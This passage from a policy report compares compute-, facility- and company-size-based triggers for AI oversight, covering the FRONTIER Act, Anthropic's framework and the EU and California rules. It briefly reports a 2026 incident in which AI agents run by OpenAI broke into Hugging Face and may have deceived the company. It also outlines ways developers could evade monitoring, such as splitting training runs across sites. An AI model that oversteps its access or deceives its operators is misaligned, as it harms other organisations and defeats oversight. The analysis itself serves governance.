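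*Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 article in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argued that developers could get around rules requiring data centers to check large customers. A developer could divide a training run into "perhaps as few as 3 or 4" parts to keep each site below the threshold. The article also listed reasons this might not work. The sites have to keep billions of changing parameters synchronized, and light takes time to travel through the fiber between them. At the time, nobody knew whether training could be split between companies' data centers or across different kinds of chips.

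OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters, but it was combining large ones, not hiding a run in small ones. Barnett considers distributed training one of the main ways to make a dangerous model on small, unmonitored clusters, but doesn't measure how much efficiency a developer would lose by dividing a run this way.

Reinforcement learning is probably easier to divide among sites. One site can do the learning while others generate attempts, which are only text. The learning site must then send out the updated parameters. Barnett estimates that the parameters of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which a 100-gigabit link can carry in 80 seconds. A developer that updated every few minutes could spread the generation over several sites, each of which would look as if it were serving customers.

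Barnett suggests that governments could limit the total memory of the chips in an unmonitored cluster, or lower the size at which monitoring begins. Internet providers could also look for the data traffic that links the sites, though a skilled developer might disguise it. Lower thresholds also mean more inspections. At 5 megawatts, the bill would cover any site that could reach 10^25 operations in three months, but it would also cover many more ordinary data centers.

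### Facilities abroad

A national reporting rule can miss computing power that a company uses in another country. Commerce's 2024 proposal covered the foreign branches of American companies, but it might not have covered subsidiaries set up under foreign law. H.R. 9183's reports go to an American environmental agency, and the bill does not mention sites abroad.

Chinese companies' use of foreign data centers shows how easily computing work can cross borders. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips after the United States restricted chip exports to China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Companies in China could not buy the chips but could apparently rent time on them in these countries.

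Commerce's November rule addresses this by regulating the chips, which remain subject to American export rules after they leave the country. Suppliers also need a license to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Katten notes that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt but must report monthly, so Commerce will learn something about American companies' own clusters there.

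Other countries and chipmakers can fill some of the gaps. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia will require data centers to disclose their chip imports and power use. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

These measures still depend on knowing who has the chips. Barnett points out that smuggled chips may leave no financial records and that governments may not want inspectors in military data centers. He also notes that a few large data centers hold most of the world's AI chips by performance. For now, a handful of governments could cover most of the computing power, though a small share in unreported buildings could be enough for a large training run.

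### Work that needs only a few chips

Facility reports are least useful for work that fits on a small number of chips. Barnett says a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. Someone who downloads gpt-oss-120b can have it make many long attempts at one problem on a single H100, which no plausible facility threshold would cover. If training keeps getting more efficient, ordinary hardware may eventually be enough to train dangerous models too.

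Large-scale use is easier to see because it needs a lot of chips and power. For a government concerned about AI replacing many workers or doing most of a laboratory's research, capacity reports would be a useful measure of how much of that work a company's AI could do, even if they didn't show how much it had done.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face involved far less computation. Suppose the 1,200 agents each wrote 10 million tokens with a model of 500 billion active parameters, and the chips ran at a tenth of their rated speed. The agents would then have needed about 80 H100s, drawing roughly 0.1 megawatts, over the 17 days that the outside investigators studied. Even if OpenAI had reported its electricity use daily, an increase of that size would have been too small to distinguish from its other electricity use.

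## The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's proposal: rules keyed to company size

The agents that broke into Hugging Face used too little electricity to stand out in a data center's records, but the company that ran them was easy to find. A company-based trigger selects developers by revenue or spending, and lawmakers can then require them to report on any of their work, including models they never release. Two American proposals from the summer of 2026 combine company size with a compute threshold.

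### The case for regulating the company

Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan make the case for regulating companies instead of models in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. They argue that those who set model thresholds did not anticipate reasoning models such as o1.

They also warn about continual learning, in which a model keeps learning while people use it. At present, a developer can add up the operations when training ends. If a model learned from every customer, training would never end, and a thousand customers with separate copies would soon have a thousand different models. A rule that applies to each model might then require a thousand totals and reports from one company.

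The company also decides how to test models, who can use them and how to contain them. OpenAI's failures in July involved how it isolated its agents and how its teams shared warnings. Officials could have asked about both without knowing how many operations it took to train any model. Bank supervisors similarly examine a bank's controls and reserves instead of approving each loan.

Rules keyed to company size depend on dangerous abilities appearing first at the companies that spend the most. That assumption is reasonable for now, because a developer needs staff, chips and many experiments to find any new method. It is weaker for abilities that already exist, because others can often copy them cheaply.

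### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act*, on 23 July 2026. The Act defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer, and two higher tiers depend on money.

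| Tier | Condition | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a frontier model | Publish a report when deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months | Register; publish a risk framework; hire an outside auditor every year; send summaries of the risks of internal use, normally every three months |
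| Very large frontier developer | Also had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period | Hire a licensed outside organization to assess its safety work continuously, with a report at least every six months |

The figures are lower than they look because they cover 36 months of spending. A company reaches $1 billion by spending an average of $28 million a month. The bill counts money spent on AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, so a company that moved its budget from pre-training to reinforcement learning would stay in the same tier. Recording the spending as a long-term investment wouldn't lower the total either.

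An earlier draft by the same sponsors, from June, had a simpler test. According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), it defined a large developer as a company that had trained a frontier model and had at least $500 million in annual revenue. A research laboratory with $60 million in sales and $2 billion in spending over three years would have been too small under that draft, but large under the July bill.

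The bill includes "other substantial modification" in the count of training operations, but oddly defines the term as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model. Its examples include releasing the parameters and "adding a new feature". Giving a model a strong new tool could therefore require a new report, which it probably doesn't under the state laws. A long run of reinforcement learning might not require one if customers used the model in the same way as before and the result didn't count as a new model. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write clearer criteria.

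The bill would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in better than California's law did, because the bill counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. It doesn't define "loss of control". If Internal Model 1 or GPT-5.6 Sol was trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the agents' behavior counted as a loss of control, OpenAI would have had to report by 23 July, three days after it traced the attack to its agents.

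According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. The power would apply to frontier developers of every size, but only to their frontier models. A model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations would not count as one, so the Secretary could not halt it, regardless of its danger or its developer's wealth.

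### The bill in December 2026

The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), but none appears to have taken place by early December. Democrats take over the committee in January, and Frank Pallone is in line to chair it (Keith, 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*). The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress.

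Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act. The July version would bar states from imposing new duties on developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November she released a summary of a version that would let stronger state laws stand, and that the full text was still not public ten days later.

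This affects how easily anyone could fix a badly chosen trigger. A state that thought 10^26 operations was too high could probably add a lower threshold or a spending rule of its own under Trahan's version, but probably not under the July version.

Trahan (2026) described further changes in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, an essay published on 1 December. Independent evaluators would work inside the largest laboratories, and developers would have to report near misses as well as critical incidents. The government could order specific corrections, or pause a model, when a developer failed to reduce catastrophic risk adequately. That sounds like a lower bar than the July text's requirement of imminent risk. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that the new version would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. These changes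 mostly concern what developers must do and what the government can order, and there is no sign that Trahan plans to change the threshold of 10^26 operations.

Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* lists the FRONTIER Act among the bipartisan proposals that have an advantage in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes, and notes that President Trump can veto any bill that passes. A version without a Republican sponsor might lose that advantage.

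### Anthropic's two conditions

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, written mainly for the US federal government. It would cover a developer that meets both of these conditions:

- It develops models that require more than 10^25 training operations.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

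Because the second condition uses "or", a company that spends $2 billion a year and sells nothing meets it. Under the FRONTIER Act, that company would stay in the lowest tier because it had no revenue. The framework doesn't specify which operations count toward 10^25. It suggests that lawmakers might later add a threshold based on capabilities, since the training compute needed to make a dangerous model may fall.

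The two proposals also differ in what a covered company must report. The FRONTIER Act's duties apply to frontier models. The risk report in Anthropic's proposal, due at least every six months, would cover every model the company offers to outsiders and any substantially riskier model it uses internally. Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 2 × 10^26 operations and distils it into a popular student model with 8 × 10^24. Anthropic's proposal would require the company to include the student in its risk report, but the FRONTIER Act would require no report on it.

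Anthropic would also require a separate document for a general release when a model above the threshold is materially more capable in a dangerous field than the company's earlier covered models, or has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable one. Such a gain in capability would trigger the document whatever method produced it. But the developer would judge whether a change was material, at least until an outside evaluator reviewed its work.

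The framework does less about incidents. It counts a loss of control as an incident only if someone dies or is injured, so OpenAI's break-in would qualify only if its agents had deceived the company in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. The remedies Anthropic lists for unsafe models restrict deployment and use but, unlike those in the FRONTIER Act, don't include an order to stop development. The proposal would cover Anthropic but could also benefit it, because covered companies would have a channel for reporting distillation attacks to the government, and Anthropic has accused several competitors of such attacks.

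### What company size adds to a compute threshold

If a rule applies only to large companies that do large training runs, the company-size condition exempts universities and small firms that train big models. It doesn't extend the rule to developers whose models are too small, however much they spend.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could spend about $880 million training models without becoming a frontier developer. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price of about $70 million for 10^26 operations, that would pay for fourteen models trained with 9 × 10^25 operations each, none of which would be a frontier model. This spending would put the company close to the large tier, but only frontier developers can be in that tier.

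A company that has crossed the threshold once remains a frontier developer. Even so, if it trained one model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and a better successor with 6 × 10^25, it would not have to report on the successor.

Anthropic's lower compute threshold, 10^25 operations, makes the problem much smaller. A training run of that size would cost about $7 million, or 0.7 per cent of the $1 billion a company must spend to qualify by its research budget. Almost any company spending that much to build general-purpose models will have trained one above the threshold. Anthropic's test is therefore almost a rule on spending and revenue alone, while the FRONTIER Act remains a compute threshold with extra duties for rich companies.

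A rule on spending alone could require reports from any company that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the past year. Four invented developers show how the three rules differ:

| Developer | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's proposal | Spending alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich laboratory: spends $3 billion a year; largest model 6 × 10^25 operations | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
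| New spin-off: $600 million spent in eight months; no revenue; first model 2 × 10^26 | Covered, lowest tier | Not covered | Not covered |
| Scaffold company: spends $1.2 billion a year; trains no models | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, if scaffolds count as AI development |
| Open-weight developer abroad: spends $400 million a year; earns $100 million; largest model 4 × 10^25 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

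The rich laboratory's largest model cost about $42 million to train, 1.4 per cent of its annual budget. The rest of the budget could pay for reinforcement learning on other models, teacher models that generate training data, or long computation when models are used. If the laboratory kept every model below 10^25 operations, it would also fall outside Anthropic's proposal, but few companies with $3 billion a year would accept that limit just to avoid reporting.

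The spin-off shows why a spending rule shouldn't simply replace a compute threshold. Its model used twice the FRONTIER Act's compute threshold and cost about $140 million, so a new company can train such a model long before it counts as large. If the spin-off keeps spending $75 million a month, its $900 million a year will never meet Anthropic's spending condition. Its total spending would pass the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion in the fourteenth month, but it would still need $50 million in revenue to reach the large tier.

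The FRONTIER Act counts the revenue and spending of a company's affiliates, so a spin-off that its parent still controls could enter a higher tier at once. However, the bill defines an affiliate only by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, a subsidiary would count if its parent owned it through a holding company, but not if the parent owned it directly. This is probably a drafting mistake, but a company's lawyers could use it. If founders left to start a new company and their old company kept only a minority share, the old company's spending would not count. Anthropic's scope provisions don't mention affiliates.

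Only the spending rule would cover the scaffold company, and only if that rule defined AI development to include software around a model. The reports would also have to cover both systems and models. No threshold based on company size would reach an individual researcher like Land.

None of the three rules covers the foreign developer, although the EU's threshold would cover its model if the company put it on the European market. Spending more wouldn't necessarily bring a foreign company into the FRONTIER Act's higher tiers, because the bill counts spending "in interstate or foreign commerce". A company that pays its own country's engineers and data centers could argue that this spending is outside American commerce. If it trained an open model above 10^26 operations, the lowest tier might apply, but American officials would struggle to collect a fine, and an order to the developer couldn't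 recall copies people had already downloaded.

A rule that applied to any company meeting either a compute threshold or a spending threshold would cover the rich laboratory, the spin-off and perhaps the scaffold company. It would also cover some companies that pose little risk, such as a carmaker that spends $1 billion a year on AI for self-driving cars but builds nothing like a language model. Lawmakers could limit the spending condition to companies that train general-purpose models or build products on them. The rule would still miss the foreign developer unless the compute threshold were lower.

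### What the California report recommends

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics for advice on regulating advanced AI. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), compares thresholds based on the developer (such as its number of employees), cost (such as training compute), the model (such as its test results), and impact (such as its number of users). It describes general thresholds for developers as mostly undesirable in the current AI industry. It calls compute the most attractive measure of cost, but says it is better to combine it with other measures for most purposes. It also describes risk tests and evidence of real effects as promising, though both are harder to use in practice.

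This objection to a spending rule is weaker than it appears. The number of employees is a poor measure of an AI developer, since a few hundred people can train a leading model. Research spending is closer to what the report calls cost, because it includes the chips and experiments that make a model capable. The report also advises combining measures, which leaves lawmakers to choose how to combine them. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's proposal both do so in a way that narrows their rules, while joining the same measures with "or" would widen them.

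### Size, accounts and cheaper models

A company's size is not the same as the risk it poses, and lawmakers often choose size thresholds to limit the burden on small firms. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), an announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, co-sponsor Rep. Scott Franklin says that tying coverage to research spending lets smaller companies avoid unnecessary paperwork. Revenue is a particularly poor measure of risk because it roughly tracks how much customers use a company's products, and a laboratory with no customers can still build a model that helps with cyberattacks. Spending is a better measure because a company has to pay for almost every route to a more capable model, but money can also go to failed or harmless projects.

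Companies can also arrange their accounts to report less AI spending. A developer might give a partner shares in exchange for using chips the partner bought, then argue that it had spent nothing. It might also classify research computation as serving customers, which is hard to check when the same chips do both. Even so, financial records have an advantage over operation counts because many companies already have outside auditors, and investors and tax authorities have their own reasons to look for false figures. Auditors would need a common definition of AI research spending, since companies don't normally report it separately.

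A spending threshold also misses more developers as a dangerous ability becomes cheaper to build. If the cost of building a model with that ability falls threefold a year, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $110 million in two years. A developer with that budget would be below Anthropic's spending condition and the FRONTIER Act's large tier.

Supporters of company-based rules can answer that the large companies would already have reported the ability, giving governments about two years to prepare. Such a warning doesn't stop a small developer, but it could help others defend themselves. Anthropic devotes the second half of its framework to defenses against biological and cyber attacks, wherever the attackers get their tools. It estimates that the most important defenses, such as disease surveillance and medical stockpiles, take years to build, so two years' notice might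 not be enough.

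## How fast each rule goes out of date, and who can change it

A spending rule misses more developers as capable models get cheaper. A compute threshold has the same weakness, and it also covers more ordinary models as budgets grow.

### Ordinary models above the threshold

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, if a government sets its threshold at the size of the largest current training run, the largest run two years later will be about 25 times the threshold. If the trend lasted until 2030, the largest models would take about 3,000 times as much compute to train as those of early 2026.

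When GPT-4 came out in 2023, few if any other models had passed 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold. Two years later, Epoch AI listed 33 models above it. The projection that Baker Botts cites would put California's threshold in much the same position in 2027.

The amount of computing a dollar buys also grows about 1.3-fold each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). At that rate, 10^26 operations would cost about $15 million in 2030, down from the $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimated for 2024. A threshold meant to exempt universities and small firms would by then cover some of them.

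A threshold that is too low is the milder failure. Officials read reports on models that no longer stand out, and developers spend time writing them, but a government can fix this by raising the threshold.

### The same capability below the threshold

Better methods and data let a developer reach a given capability with fewer training operations. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and measure it as a yearly rate. If the rate is threefold a year, a developer next year will need a third of the operations that the same result takes today.

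The standard estimate of algorithmic progress is threefold a year, from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* uses a slower rate, a doubling every 16 months, or about 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives tenfold a year as a best guess. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds 16-fold or about 60-fold a year, depending on how he averages his data.

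The table shows how many operations a developer would need to match a model that takes 10^26 today:

| Progress per year | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 3.5 × 10^25 | 7.4 × 10^24 |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.1 × 10^23 |
| 10-fold | 10^24 | 10^21 |
| 16-fold | 3.9 × 10^23 | 9.5 × 10^19 |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^17 |

If the training compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year, a capability that first appears at California's threshold will drop below the EU's in a little over two years. If it falls 16-fold a year, this will take ten months.

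The fastest rates are unlikely to last five years. If they did, a single A100 running at its rated speed could rebuild a leading model in half a week in 2031, using 9.5 × 10^19 operations, and nobody expects that. A comparison over a longer period also gives a slower rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3, which came out five years earlier, and scored much higher on a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI calculates a rate of two- to fivefold a year from that gain.

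### Why the estimates differ

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Ho and colleagues studied pre-training from 2012 to 2023, while Scher studied models from 2023 to 2025 and included post-training. Scher also measured catch-up, meaning how quickly other developers match a capability after someone first reaches it. Progress at the frontier, meaning how much the best models improve through better methods, may be slower than catch-up.

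Catch-up is the better measure for a reporting rule, because the rule fails when somebody else reaches the same capability below the threshold. Catch-up rates also include distillation, in which a student model's compute total leaves out its teacher's training. That omission is a flaw in a study of algorithms, but the EU and probably California count compute the same way.

The data are also thin. For each level of performance on a combined benchmark index, Scher drew a line through the models that had each reached it with less compute than any before. Each line uses only two to eight models, and the slopes range from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models directly and found reductions of 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but it calls the method "quite unreliable". Comparing models released close together can produce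 implausible yearly rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed would fall about 244-million-fold (5^12).

Benchmarks probably exaggerate the gains as well. A reader commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objected that developers increasingly tune models to the tests, that test questions leak into training data, and that newer models spend more computation on each answer. The reader declined Scher's offer to bet on his estimate, but still forecast that the compute needed for one high score would fall about 13-fold in a year. Scher expected about 20-fold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate was between 2 and 200.

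The cause of this progress is also disputed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run: the switch from an older design to the transformer, and training on more data for each parameter. In its experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. If so, developers gained efficiency largely because they kept building bigger models, and the gains would slow if budgets stopped growing. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and the paper extrapolates to 10^23.

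Epoch AI thinks better data explain much of the rest, partly because models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. The Epoch AI author's 80 per cent range for the fall in compute needed to reach a given capability is 2-fold to 50-fold a year. The compute needed would drop from 10^26 operations to 10^25 in seven months at the fastest rate and in three years and four months at the slowest.

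A government can't use a single threshold both to avoid reports on ordinary models and to keep track of a particular dangerous ability. The first goal calls for raising the threshold about fivefold a year, and the second for lowering it threefold a year or more.

### If transformative AI arrives early

Transformative AI means AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasts of related milestones differ by decades. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI system would build its successor without human involvement at about 30 per cent by 2027 and roughly 60 per cent by the end of 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2050 as the median expert's date for artificial general intelligence, assuming that it arrives before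 2100. The two forecasts concern different events, but a government could reasonably plan around either one.

Rough estimates of the computation used to train GPT-6 Astra run from about 2 × 10^26 to 1.3 × 10^27 operations. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, after two more years of fivefold annual growth, the leading models would use between about 5 × 10^27 and 3 × 10^28. A new method might let a company use a tenth of that, as reasoning training apparently did around the time of GPT-5, but its model would still use at least five times California's threshold.

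Recent growth rates suggest that compute thresholds would still pick out the right companies, but would be less likely to show what those companies were doing. California's transparency report is due when a developer deploys a model, and a system that builds its successor could do all its work before then. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because the model is already above it. The government would need a reporting duty that starts earlier or covers internal use.

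Automated research could undermine this reasoning. If doubling research effort more than doubles training efficiency, AI systems that do research could improve their successors faster and faster. Some estimates of this return are above that threshold and others are below it. Epoch AI's author doubts that progress would keep accelerating, because some methods show their value only in large training runs, and an AI company would have to wait for chips. The author still gives about a 15 per cent chance that automated research would bring a 100,000-fold gain in one year. A model that would have taken 10^28 operations to train would then take 10^23, which is only the EU's guide figure for a general-purpose model.

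In that case the leading laboratory's best model could be far below every threshold for frontier models. The laboratory would still count as a frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act but would not have to report on the new model. Anthropic's proposal would work better because, once a company qualifies, the company's risk report covers its riskier internal models regardless of their operation count.

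### If it arrives late

If transformative AI arrives late, the dangerous capabilities that come before it would have more time to spread to small developers, but the first transformative model could still be very large. Suppose it appears in 2045 and takes 10^29 operations to train. If the operations needed to match it fell threefold a year, other developers could do so with 10^26 about six years later. At 16-fold a year, they would need two and a half years. The threshold would therefore probably cover the first such model but miss many of its successors.

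Abilities that take less computation would have spread long before. Suppose helping with a serious cyberattack takes a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2026. If the computation needed falls threefold a year, a model with the same ability would take about 1.7 × 10^21 operations in 2036. One H100 at 35 per cent utilization could do that in eight weeks, and no rule based on company size or electricity use would cover it.

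Facility reports would go out of date at the same speed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* calculates that if the computing power needed falls threefold a year, a training run that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024. At that rate, a run that fills a site at the bill's 50-megawatt threshold today would need about 5 megawatts in two years.

The California Legislature found in *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that new legislation may then be needed.

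It is uncertain whether threefold progress can last a decade. If *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress* is right, progress would slow once companies could no longer afford much larger runs, and a threshold would stay useful for longer. Small developers could still gain abilities through distillation and better data. A late arrival might also mean that today's methods had stalled and a different one had succeeded. Barnett warns that a much more efficient approach could make training thresholds obsolete.

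### Who can change the threshold

Lawmakers can let officials change the threshold or keep that decision for themselves. In the EU, Article 51 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware make that necessary. The Commission does this by delegated act, which changes details of a law without new legislation. It can raise or lower the threshold and add benchmarks and other indicators.

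Article 97, as adopted in 2024, limits the Commission's power to make changes. The Commission must consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. Either can also revoke the power. A change normally takes effect within three to six months of the Commission adopting it.

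California's legislature kept the power to change the definitions in SB 53. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but lawmakers replaced this with a requirement for yearly recommendations, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Under the law, as described on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must advise the legislature by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department stopped accepting outside suggestions for the first report on 1 June 2026.

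The legislature would then have to pass a bill. An ordinary California bill takes effect on 1 January of the following year, so a bill based on advice delivered on the first deadline could change the threshold in January 2028 at the earliest, unless lawmakers passed it as an urgent measure. If the computation needed for a given capability fell threefold in the year between the advice and the change, a capability that had needed 10^26 operations would need 3.3 × 10^25. If it fell 16-fold, the capability would need about 6 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold too.

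The department's instructions also influence what it can recommend. Its advice should keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development" and on large, well-resourced developers, which points toward a higher threshold as budgets grow. The department must also prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Operation counts are simple, can be applied before training, and are easier to verify than most measures, so the instructions favor keeping them even if they become a poor match for capability. Where a federal definition fits the law's purposes, the department must align with it.

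The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "increase" the threshold by regulation, but not lower it. The same applies to the revenue and spending conditions for the Act's higher tiers. Under the House of Representatives text of July 2026, the Under Secretary would review the figures at least every two years and publish a decision with reasons. A change would take effect at least 180 days after the final rule.

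Barring the Under Secretary from lowering the thresholds makes sense for the money conditions, which inflation erodes. For compute, it conflicts with the rest of the clause, which requires the Under Secretary to choose the level that best covers models with catastrophic risk, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Those advances are the main reason to lower a compute threshold. An Under Secretary who concluded that 10^25 was the right level could say so in the published review, but only Congress could lower the threshold.

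| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The legislature, after advice from the Department of Technology | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Can the threshold fall? | Yes | Yes, by a new law | Only if Congress amends the Act |
| Can the measure change? | The Commission can add benchmarks and indicators | Yes, by a new law | Only if Congress amends the Act |
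| Review | When necessary | Every year | At least every two years |
| Delay after the decision | Normally three to six months | Usually until the next 1 January | At least 180 days |

Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill with a stricter process for changing its definition. The bill also starts with a threshold of 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

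Legislators have reasons to keep control of the threshold. A regulator who could lower it at will could bring hundreds of small developers under the law, and a company planning a training run needs to know which rules will apply when it ends. But efficiency can change faster than legislation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advised that compute thresholds may need "very frequent" updating, and that lawmakers should also provide a way to replace the measure. Of the three rules, only the EU's lets officials add a different measure without new legislation.

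### Starting with a low threshold

If a threshold is hard to lower later, a government can set it low at the start. MIRI's proposed treaty to halt the development of superintelligence does this with three figures, as Ruiloba Portilla summarizes them:

- The Strict Threshold bans any training run above 10^24 operations.
- The Monitored Threshold, at 10^22, makes developers declare a run, get approval and accept oversight.
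- The Post-training Threshold bans post-training above 10^23.

These figures would cover a large part of the industry. The treaty would have made it illegal to train OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which took 4.94 × 10^24 operations by Epoch AI's estimate, and DeepSeek-V3. The reinforcement learning that turned DeepSeek's base model into R1-Zero took at most about 6 × 10^22 operations, so the treaty would have allowed that step if the base model had been legal.

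The problem of covering ordinary models is clearest at the Monitored Threshold. All eight small models that the European Commission's guidelines use as examples are above it, including one with 600 million parameters. At Heim and Koessler's price, 10^22 operations cost about $7,000. A single server with eight H100s can do them in six weeks at 35 per cent utilization, so a university group would need approval for work it now does without reporting it.

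The treaty also restricts research that would make the thresholds less effective. Without that restriction, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in about four years if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, or in two years if they became ten times as efficient. Barnett thinks governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. He accepts that such limits would be hard to enforce and verify between countries, and that they would work much less well once AI systems could do the research themselves.

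*The Closing Window* bases its case for acting early on which mistakes governments can undo. It rates algorithmic progress and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, and distributed training as difficult to reverse. States that refuse inspections, however, might still change their minds. The paper argues that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. A government can later raise a threshold it set too low, but it can't take back an efficient training method once people know it.

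The argument is stronger for a ban than for a reporting rule. A ban fails if one dangerous model gets through, while an office can learn a lot from reports on most of the important models. Barnett himself says that comprehensive monitoring of training may not suit governments that accept lower assurance. A low reporting threshold also creates work that a ban doesn't, because officials have to read what developers send.

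A reporting rule could limit the burden of a low threshold by asking for little from developers who cross it. A developer above 10^24 operations might file a short notice with its operation count and a few test results, and officials could ask for more if the results were unusually strong. The threshold could also fall by a fixed factor each year unless officials stopped it. If it started at 10^26 operations and fell threefold a year, it would reach about 4 × 10^23 after five years. It would keep pace with a given capability only if the computation needed for that capability also fell threefold a year. If that computation fell tenfold a year instead, a capability that first took 10^26 operations would take only 10^21 after five years.

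As first steps, Barnett wants governments to require reports on AI capabilities, incidents and stocks of chips now, and to protect employees who speak out. These steps don't depend on choosing the rate correctly. The reports would still be useful if a compute threshold had gone out of date, though lawmakers would first have to decide which developers must send them.
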